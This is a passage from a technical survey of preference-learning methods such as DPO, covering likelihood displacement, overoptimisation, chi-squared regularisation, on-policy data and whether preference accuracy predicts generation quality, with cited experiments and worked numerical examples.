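One remedy, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates it from new, unlabelled responses that the policy generates. On Reddit summaries with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. DPO lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's score on MT-Bench, a chat test marked out of ten, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

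### Would training ever produce such a policy?

In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan and colleagues object that it is unclear whether DPO would ever output the reward in this counterexample. Song and colleagues show that a bad policy can meet their accuracy condition, but not that training leads to such a policy.

For a tabular model, the objection is right. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A small training step on one pair changes the log-probabilities in proportion to these amounts:

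| Response | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Preferred | $1 - \pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l)$ |
| Rejected | $-1 - \pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l)$ |
| Any other | $\pi(y_l) - \pi(y_w)$ |

The preferred response always gains probability. The probabilities of all the uncompared responses rise or fall by the same factor, so an uncompared response that starts with probability $e^{-200}$ stays negligible.

Real models share parameters between responses, and there the objection is weaker. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose a path through a tree of actions, a toy version of writing one token at a time. The data contained a single preference. They first fine-tuned the network on the preferred path, then applied DPO or one of two related methods with other loss functions, IPO and SLiC. With all three, paths outside the data gained substantial probability, while the two compared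 paths lost it. (Gopalan and colleagues' own example of DPO failing, in which the reference model covers every response equally, also relies on a shared parameter.)

### When the preferred response loses probability

During DPO training, the preferred response can become less likely even as the loss falls and the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The paper calls it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

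Razin and colleagues observed both kinds in experiments that each used one agree-or-disagree prompt from Persona, with one-word answers. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred words, then ran DPO on a single preference pair. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Trained preference | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
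|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | mainly forms of Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, other forms of No |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, other forms of Sure |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of Yes |

The shift in the last row is harmless because the probability went to the same word with different spacing or capitalisation. In the other rows, much of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

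This happens because the final layer scores each token by comparing its weight vector with the network's internal state. Training on a pair pushes the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, what they share cancels out, and the remaining direction may match a third token's vector better than the preferred token's.

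Suppose, for example, that the vectors lie on a line from negative to positive, and that training changes only the internal state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" then pushes the state in the positive direction, which favours "Yes" most of all.

| Word | Position on the line | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −1 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
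| Yes (not compared) | 2 | 0.10 | 0.74 |

The odds of "No" over "Never" have risen from 2 to 5.4, so with $\beta = 1$ the implicit margin is 1 and the reward accuracy on the pair is 100%. How good the policy is depends entirely on the true reward of "Yes", which doesn't affect the data, the training or the accuracy. If the true rewards equal the positions on the line, the policy is optimal and its regret is zero. If the true reward of "Yes" is −3 instead, training has raised the regret from 0.18 to 2.4.

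A fall in the preferred response's probability does not by itself mean that DPO has failed. Song and colleagues give an example with a linear model where the data lack the best response, and DPO can find it by making both compared responses less likely. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first. If the reference model's own responses then resemble the preferred ones, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the preferred responses is approximately $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. This is zero when the two models match and negative otherwise, so almost any change from the reference model would lower it.

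For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts how much displacement a pair will cause. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the network's internal states over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2,$$

and it is higher when the two responses look more alike to the network. They computed it for every pair in two public datasets, then trained three models on groups of 512 pairs with low, middling or high scores. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred responses lost. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred responses gained. Counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier researchers had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

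### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Displacement can undo the behaviour that training is meant to strengthen. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, and used DPO to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them.

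On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

The models already refused so often that both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, so most of the data resembled the "No" over "Never" case. The tie-breaker made little difference, since random choices gave similar results. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

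Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, adjusted for length. DPO on those pairs raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the rates fall again. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred responses also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

This is a severe test because the preference pairs were unusually similar and the models had only one behaviour to learn. DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests to Razin and colleagues that displacement is often benign in that setting.

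### Win rates that rise and then fall

In ordinary training, researchers can't label every unfamiliar response as good or bad, but they can track overall quality as the policy moves away from the reference model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this for explicit reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained a second reward model on its labels, and optimised against the second. Too much optimisation can lower the gold score, an effect known as overoptimisation.

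Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same effect in methods without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset at four points during one pass over the data and again at the end.

Win rates rose with KL divergence at first and then fell. Smaller values of $\beta$ let the policy move further, and win rates for those policies often peaked after a quarter of the data, then fell while divergence kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest for a given $\beta$ and declined almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to decline, and IPO was less prone to it than DPO or SLiC.

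The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these results. With $d$ the square root of the KL divergence, it is

$$\text{win rate} \approx d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. This curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. An ordinary quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape has no special significance.

A smaller $\beta$ can't by itself explain the decline in win rate. If the implicit reward were exact, reducing $\beta$ would raise the policy's average true reward or leave it unchanged. So if the judge's preferences track the true reward, the decline indicates that the implicit reward is wrong about the responses the policy has moved towards. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss's many minima. Their summarisation experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because one-sided labels also push margins too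 far on the responses that are in the data.

### A stronger penalty on rare responses

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to keep a policy away from responses whose rewards are uncertain. They add a second penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's own responses, while the KL divergence depends on the average of this ratio's logarithm.

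This average limits how much a reward's errors can grow. If a reward has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on pairs from the reference model, its average error when the policy generates one of the responses is at most about $\varepsilon$ times the square root of that average. Penalising the average therefore reduces the policy's reliance on rewards that may be wrong.

The resulting method, chi-squared preference optimisation, uses the DPO loss with a different implicit reward:

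$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,(\rho + \log \rho), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

It also clips the margins. The new term has little effect on common responses but heavily penalizes large increases in probability. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$. The optimal policy can make a response up to 22,000 times as likely as before under the KL penalty, but only about 9 times as likely under the combined penalty.

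Huang and colleagues prove that, for any comparison policy $\bar\pi$, the new method's average true reward falls short of $\bar\pi$'s by at most an amount of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\bar\pi} \log |\Pi|}{n}}, \qquad C^{\bar\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \bar\pi}\!\left[\frac{\bar\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

with $n$ pairs and a suitable $\beta$. The data need to cover only the policy one wants to match, whereas DPO's guarantee requires them to cover every policy in $\Pi$. The proof assumes that both responses in each pair come from the reference model, that implicit rewards are bounded, and that $\Pi$ contains the best policy under the combined penalty. It also has a factor that grows exponentially with the range of true rewards.

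One of Huang and colleagues' examples shows where the new method's benefit comes from. The reference model writes a decent response, with reward 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses have a probability of 1 in 2,000 each, and one of them has reward 1. Everything else has reward 0. In 1,000 pairs, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears, which leaves no evidence about which one is good. Suppose the learned reward model then swaps their rewards. At $\beta = 0.05$, DPO's policy writes the worthless rare response 96% of the time and gets an average reward of 0.02, far below the reference model's 0.25. The new method writes the decent response more than 99% of the time and gets almost 0.50. Raising $\beta$ to about 0.15 increases DPO's average reward to 0.47. In a more elaborate construction, however, Huang and colleagues prove that no value of $\beta$ lets DPO match the new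 method's guarantee.

They tested the method in 2024 on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes over the data | Chi-squared win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The first row is a standard DPO setting, and the difference there is within the margin of error. The new method does better when training runs too long or $\beta$ is too small, problems that a developer can often avoid by tuning. These were preliminary experiments on one task with a very small model.

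Even with unlimited data, the method converges to the best policy under the combined penalty. This policy has some regret on the KL-regularised objective that DPO was designed to maximise, but in return the method protects against errors in the reward.

### New responses from the model itself

The other approach is to collect new preference data on responses sampled from the trained policy. If training wrongly makes an unjudged response common, that response will appear in the new pairs, and raters can rate it lower. In the finite version of Song and colleagues' counterexample, the bad response would appear about 19 times in 100 pairs.

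Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse the simplest version of this idea in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In each round, the current policy generates a new batch of response pairs, raters label them, and the model minimises the DPO loss on that batch, keeping the original reference model. They show that if the batches are large enough, each round moves the policy closer to the optimal one, which makes the next batch more informative.

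Let $C$ measure how poorly the policies that training might pass through, including the starting one, cover the optimal policy. Let $R$ bound the distance between the starting and optimal parameters. To bring the parameters within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal ones, the number of pairs required is

$$\text{fixed data: at least of order } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{on-policy: at most of order } \max\!\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big),$$

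leaving out some logarithmic factors. With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and all constants set to 1, that is a million pairs of fixed data against about 39,000 on-policy pairs.

The result assumes that the policy is log-linear and can represent the optimum, and that the labels follow the true preferences. The first batch must still have roughly $C$ pairs, because the starting model has to produce some informative responses before the process can improve.

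The experiments agree with the theory. On Reddit summaries with Pythia 1.4B, the win rate kept improving over five rounds of on-policy DPO. With five passes over the first round's data, it plateaued early, and quality declined after the first pass. Both methods drew their first batch from the same source, but the on-policy runs used five times as many labelled pairs. With Llama 3 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark whose win rates correct for response length, the starting model scored 32.0%. Three passes of off-policy DPO raised this to 41.3%, while three on-policy rounds raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%. An explicit reward model supplied the labels in both experiments, so some of what the policies learned came from that model.

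On-policy data does not help every model. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds, using either the model's own responses or existing ones from UltraFeedback. The same preference model labelled both kinds. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training data | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
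|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Existing | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Existing, then existing | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Existing, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Llama did better with its own responses than with existing ones from the start. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning beforehand, did better with existing responses in the first round and with its own in the second. Phi-2 got slightly worse when it trained on its own responses.

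Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied examples first and high-quality ones later, and they propose a test for when to switch. Coverage could explain this. A weak model rarely writes a good response, so preference pairs built from its own responses mostly compare one poor answer with another. UltraFeedback's responses come from several models and may cover good answers better.

The pairs in the refusal experiment were also on-policy, yet training on them made the model refuse less. The model already refused most requests, so sampling from it produced many near-identical pairs, the kind that cause displacement. Razin and colleagues sampled the pairs only once, before training. A second batch would have contained many of the newly compliant answers, labelled as worse than refusals, and might have reversed the damage.

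## Does accuracy on preference pairs predict the quality of what the model writes?

A stored preference pair tests whether a model can recognise the better of two responses, which another model may have written. Users see only what the model itself writes. Accuracy could still be a useful guide to quality if models that recognise good responses usually write them too, but in one experiment the two abilities did not go together at all.

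### Recognising an answer without being able to write it

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Checking whether a route is a Hamiltonian cycle is easy, but finding such a route is much harder under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. In their study of why implicit rewards generalise poorly, Razin and colleagues used this task to separate the ability to judge a response from the ability to write one. They trained implicit and explicit rewards from Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter language model. Each prompt described a network with at least one Hamiltonian cycle. The preferred response listed the points in an order that formed a cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that did not.

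On new networks, the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate and the explicit reward model was 98.0% accurate. But the policy that defines the implicit reward never wrote a correct cycle, even for the networks it was trained on.

Their Theorem 1 explains how this is possible. Let $\mathcal{C}(x)$ be the set of correct responses to a prompt. Take a policy that multiplies the reference model's probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. Every correct response now has an implicit reward exactly $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one, so the implicit reward is 100% accurate. But the total probability of a correct response satisfies

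$$\pi(\mathcal{C}(x) \mid x) \;\le\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal{C}(x) \mid x)\; e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

The factor is the same for every prompt, so if the reference model's chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as problems get longer, the policy's chance does too.

Ten points, for example, have about 3.6 million possible orders. If the network contains a single cycle, 20 of those orders trace it (ten starting points and two directions), so a reference model that picks orders at random succeeds once in 181,440 attempts. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 0.5, the factor is 148, so the policy succeeds only about once in 1,200 attempts, even though its implicit reward ranks every pair correctly.

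This policy would be optimal if the true reward of a correct cycle were only 0.5 higher than that of anything else, because the KL penalty for moving further from such a poor reference model would outweigh the gain in reward. But with a gap of 0.5, only 62% of raters would prefer the correct cycle, and in the experiment every label favoured it. With a gap of 5, the optimal policy in the ten-point example would almost always write a correct cycle, and a policy that never did would have a regret of at least 3.8. The policy in the experiment was therefore far from optimal, even allowing for its weak reference model, despite its near-perfect implicit reward.

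The theorem proves only that a policy can judge preference pairs accurately without writing well, and a policy may still do both. At a margin of 5 and the same $\beta$, the factor is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, which is large enough to allow almost any improvement.

### Chat models that misrank most pairs

Conversely, usable models often have poor ranking accuracy, a measure that ignores the reference model. Chen and colleagues tested popular chat models of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO, on several public preference datasets. The models generally ranked fewer than 60% of the pairs correctly. On the dataset with several raters per pair, four models scored between 40% and 42%, worse than guessing.

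Much of that is because longer responses have lower probability. When the researchers corrected for length, the same four models scored 53% or 54%.

Using the same correction for length, Chen and colleagues calculated that an optimal policy at the median $\beta$ would score 73% for Gemma and 97% or 98% for the other three. They call the difference between these scores and the models' actual scores an alignment gap. Part of this gap may have little to do with DPO or RLHF, because the calculation assumes perfect training on the test pairs, which the models' developers may never have used.

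A training experiment avoids that problem. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In Pythia 2.8B, the loss fell steadily and margins grew. But when held-out loss reached its lowest point, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it originally ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after that, when the model was already overfitting.

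### Why the optimal policy can misrank too

Chen and colleagues conclude that the DPO objective is poorly suited to correcting rankings. But a correct ranking isn't always what the objective asks for. Suppose that the reference model gives the preferred response one hundredth of the rejected response's probability, and that 70% of raters agree on which is better. By the formula for the optimal policy, the ratio of the two probabilities should become

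$$0.01 \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is 0.023, so the rejected response is still 43 times as likely under the optimal policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 48. Both policies are optimal for their own $\beta$, and both have the same, exactly correct implicit margin of 0.85. Reward accuracy on the pair is therefore 100% for both, but ranking accuracy is 0% at $\beta = 1$ and 100% at $\beta = 0.1$.

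Chen and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 gives the point at which a ranking flips. Let $c$ be the logarithm of the reference model's odds in favour of the rejected response. The policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when the DPO loss on it is at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. At that point, the implicit reward predicts that a share $\sigma(\beta c)$ of raters choose the preferred response. The same share is also the level of agreement above which the optimal policy ranks the pair correctly. With $\beta = 0.1$, the values are:

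| Log-odds for the rejected response, $c$ | Loss needed for a correct ranking | Rater agreement needed for the optimal policy to rank correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 4.6 | 0.49 | 61% |
| 20 | 0.13 | 88% |
| 47 | 0.009 | 99.1% |

The last row is not an extreme case. Yang and colleagues used Llama 3 8B Instruct as the reference model and found that its log-odds on pairs from a version of UltraFeedback had a standard deviation of 47. Differences in length can easily produce log-odds this large. If every token in both responses has a log-probability of −0.5, a preferred response of 300 tokens has log-odds of 100 against it when the rejected one has 100 tokens.

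Yang and colleagues estimate that the RLHF-optimal policy would misrank 45.5% of these pairs, though the exact figure depends on the scale of the true reward. They report an average reward gap divided by $\beta$ of 0.20, so the average gap is 0.02 at $\beta = 0.1$. With a gap that small, raters would choose the better response only 50.5% of the time. That seems too close to indifference, and the rewards may come from a scoring model with a different scale. But even if every pair had a gap of 1.39, at which raters would choose the better response 80% of the time, about a third of the pairs would still be misranked if the log-odds are roughly normally distributed. Chen and colleagues report higher accuracy for optimal policies, but on other data, in which unanimous raters imply a very large gap.

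Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF differ on these misranked pairs. In an appendix, they accept that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response the optimal policy favours, which leaves one-sided labels as the remaining explanation. In practice, DPO's push towards the preferred response weakens as a pair's margin improves. A pair's weight in the gradient starts at 0.5, and for a pair with $c = 47$ it has fallen to 0.009 by the time the pair is about to flip to the correct order. Many pairs therefore end up with a better margin but still in the wrong order.

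### What happens when training forces the right ranking?

Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a reward to the RLHF objective for ranking the recorded pairs correctly. This leads to a DPO loss with an extra margin that the policy has to overcome:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\rho_w}{\rho_l} - \gamma\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

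Here $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the ratios of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's, as in the original DPO loss, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the constraint. A large enough $\gamma$ provably makes the optimal policy for this loss rank every training pair correctly.

The formula can't apply directly to long text. For a response with probability $e^{-200}$, the term in brackets exceeds $10^{86}$, and no realistic margin could offset it. In the experiments, performance changed noticeably as $\gamma$ varied between 0.1 and 0.4, so the code presumably uses some kind of per-token probability.

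The main test started from Llama 3 8B Instruct. CPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO 28.9%. The gap was much wider when the researchers first damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the rest. DPO then scored between 15% and 17% on AlpacaEval 2, and CPO between 24% and 28%.

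Better ranking may not explain CPO's higher win rate. Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler fix that treats the reference model as neutral wherever it favours the rejected response, so that the policy itself has to prefer the better one. This fix reached a length-corrected win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO under the same judge. If the gain came from correcting the ranking, the simpler fix should have done nearly as well.

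The constraint also changes the definition of an optimal policy. The original objective would leave a misranked pair alone if correcting it required too much divergence from the reference model, but CPO corrects it anyway. This makes sense when the reference model is bad, as in the damaged versions, but less sense when the log-odds reflect only a difference in length.

### Ranking accuracy and win rate during training

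Chen and colleagues also compared ranking accuracy with the quality of generated text. They saved Pythia 2.8B at intervals during DPO training, had each version answer 500 prompts from the training set, and used GPT-4 to compute win rates. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the model's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

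In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference model's term in the DPO loss by factors from 0 to 2. Larger factors kept the policy closer to the reference model, and ranking accuracy and win rate then moved together. With small factors, the two diverged. Chen and colleagues suspect that increasing margins too much damages writing skills the model learned in pretraining.

The loss on held-out pairs was still falling when the win rate began to drop, so a developer who watched only that loss would have trained for too long. The early agreement between ranking accuracy and win rate is also weaker evidence that accuracy predicts quality than it seems, since any two measures that improve at the start of training will correlate. The win rates come from one small model and one dataset, but their decline resembles the overoptimisation curves that Rafailov and colleagues found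 for summaries.

### Why a lower loss need not mean a higher win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that win rate is the only sound way to evaluate a model from preference data alone. They require two things of a measure. For a single prompt, response and competing response, a better score must mean that more raters prefer the model's response. Across many prompts and responses, the measure must weight each prompt by how often it occurs and each response by how often the model or its competitor writes it. They prove that only win rate, or a version of it that applies an increasing function to each preference probability, meets both requirements. Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy fail the second, because a pair in the dataset counts fully even if the model would never write either response.

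Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average true reward is equivalent to a win rate computed with log-odds. A win rate does not include the KL penalty, so a higher win rate does not by itself mean lower regret.

The DPO loss fails to measure the quality of what the model writes for two reasons. First, it averages over stored pairs, so it can fall while the policy moves probability to bad responses outside the data. Second, it measures how well the implicit reward predicts raters' choices, not how often raters choose what the model writes. The second problem remains even if the model writes fresh responses throughout training and the number of labels is unlimited.

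Zhang and Ranganath give an example with one prompt and three responses, A, B and C. 90% of raters prefer A to B, and 60% prefer B to C. Each comparison is between a response from the policy and one from the reference model, and $\beta$ is 1. The table adds the optimal policy, the regret and the reward accuracy on the three pairs, all calculated from the same numbers.

| Policy | A, B, C | DPO loss | Reward accuracy | Win rate over reference | Regret |
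|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% | 0.45 |
| First policy | 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.59 | 67% | 69.3% | 0.20 |
| Second policy | 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 | 0.64 | 100% | 70.8% | 0.15 |
| Optimal policy | 0.54, 0.30, 0.16 | 0.48 | 100% | 68.6% | 0 |

The first policy has a lower loss than the second, but also a lower win rate and a higher regret. Its loss is lower because of the pair B and C. The second policy ranks the pair correctly, but its implicit reward predicts that 97% of raters will choose B, which is far too high. The first policy ranks the pair incorrectly, predicting 15%, but the logarithm in the loss penalises the second policy's overconfident prediction more.

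Choosing by reward accuracy would have picked the better of these two policies. But the second has the same reward accuracy as the optimal policy, and its win rate is higher, because the optimal policy gives up some wins to stay closer to the reference model.

Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing between saved versions of a model by win rate instead of loss. The DPO loss still has its minimum at the right policy when the data and the model are adequate, but reducing the loss during training doesn't always improve the text.

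### Does accuracy predict more for explicit reward models?

An explicit reward model doesn't generate text, so its accuracy can affect writing quality only through a policy trained on it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured this link in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies for it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the proxy's accuracy with the share of the possible improvement in true reward that a policy achieved when optimised for the proxy.

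Wen and colleagues optimised for reward in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws several responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest reward. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the model itself. The rank correlation between accuracy and performance was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. They call the relationship weak, which seems harsh for correlations of this size, but policies trained on equally accurate rewards did sometimes perform very differently.

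These numbers could overstate how well accuracy predicts output quality in practice. The ten reward models differed mainly in the amount of random label noise, whereas real reward models also have systematic faults, such as a bias towards long answers. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, so they also measure something other than regret.

The choice of test pairs also matters. For PPO, accuracy predicted performance best when the test compared very good responses with middling ones, presumably because PPO moves the policy towards high-reward text. For best-of-n, comparing middling responses with poor ones worked better. Accuracy on maths prompts had a 0.61 correlation with best-of-n performance on maths, but only 0.15 with PPO performance.

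Results for public benchmarks are similarly mixed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on *RewardBench* led to worse policies. Malik and colleagues report that scores on its successor, RewardBench 2, correlate strongly with best-of-n performance and are helpful but less decisive for predicting PPO performance. They advise against simply choosing the top-ranked reward model, because a high-scoring one could still produce a poor policy if it came from a different model family than the policy.

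### When a perfect ranking is a poor teacher

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify one reason for these failures in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Reinforcement learning needs differences in reward between the responses that the policy currently writes. If those responses all score about the same, the gradient is close to zero, even if the tiny differences put them in perfect order. The relevant quantity is the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

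$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

Dividing all reward differences by ten lowers the variance a hundredfold and raises this lower limit by a factor of about 4.6. For a tabular policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can provably be arbitrarily slow to improve the policy, while an almost completely inaccurate one is fast because it scores one good response much higher than everything else.

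They tested the idea on Pythia 2.8B, with a strong existing reward model as the true reward. Five learned reward models had accuracies of 59% to 66% on the policy's own responses, and variances between 0.31 and 0.63. A sixth kept the true reward's ranking but shrank the differences between scores, so its accuracy was 100% and its variance 0.11. It improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes over the data, one of the learned models worked better than the true reward.

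After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. The second correlation was negative partly because the comparison included a perfectly accurate reward model built to make learning slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy mattered more as training went on. Policies trained on the learned rewards levelled off sooner and could start to get worse, and those trained on more accurate rewards usually reached a given quality with less divergence from the starting model.

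The two studies seem to disagree about whether to test reward models on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on stored responses but low accuracy on the policy's own worked poorly for training the policy. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the optimised model's own responses. The results probably differ because Razin and colleagues trained their reward models on responses from different sources, so each model was accurate on different text, whereas Wen and colleagues varied only the label noise, which would reduce accuracy on all text alike.

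Zhang and Ranganath's experiments also suggest that a more accurate reward isn't always more useful. They trained Pythia 2.8B with PPO on two datasets at four values of $\beta$, once with a learned reward model that was 81% to 83% accurate and once with the exact preference probabilities of the judge that later computed the win rates. The learned reward model produced the higher win rate in all eight settings. The exact reward compared each response with a single random response from the starting model, which adds noise, so the result may reflect the difficulty of optimisation more than the effect of accuracy.

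### Errors that help

In 2026, some of the same researchers went further and showed that a wrong reward can speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse reinforcement learning with a simplified policy and exact gradients in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In the simplest case, each response has its own score, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the score of response $y$ changes at the rate

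$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. A response gains quickly if it is already common and better than average, even if it is mediocre.

Suppose a policy writes a mediocre response with reward 0.6 half the time, an excellent one with reward 1 just 1% of the time, and a worthless one with reward 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.31. The mediocre response's score initially rises 21 times as fast as the excellent one's, and the policy can keep favouring the mediocre response for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of 0, only the excellent response's score rises.

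Shang and colleagues also identify harmless errors. A wrong reward for a response that the starting model almost never writes has little effect on a training run of limited length. A wrong reward also usually doesn't matter if it is below the policy's starting average, unless it belongs to the best response available.

Versions of accuracy based on this analysis give more weight to harmful mistakes. For Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, they usually predicted performance after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

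### Which of these findings apply to DPO?

DPO has no second stage in which a policy slowly learns from the implicit reward. The policy is already optimal for that reward, so a low variance can't delay it. Variance instead shows how far the policy has moved. Because the implicit reward is $\beta$ times a log-probability ratio, small changes satisfy

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat r_\theta)}{2\beta^2},$$

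with the variance taken over the policy's own responses. An accurate implicit reward with almost no variance belongs to a policy that has barely changed. The finding about slow teachers would apply only if a developer used the implicit reward to train another model by reinforcement learning.

Errors in an explicit reward model can help training, but this benefit doesn't carry over to DPO's implicit reward. If an explicit reward model scores a mediocre response too low, reinforcement learning may reach a better response sooner. If the implicit reward for a mediocre response is too low, the policy writes that response less often than the optimal policy would, which is a loss under the regret formula. On-policy DPO could be a partial exception, since avoiding mediocre responses in one round might leave more room for excellent ones in the next batch, but none of these studies tests that.

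The most important difference concerns rare responses. Reinforcement learning is unlikely to sample a response with a starting probability of $e^{-200}$, so an error in its explicit reward is normally harmless. But DPO can raise the probability of such a response without sampling it, as in the earlier example based on Song and colleagues' counterexample.

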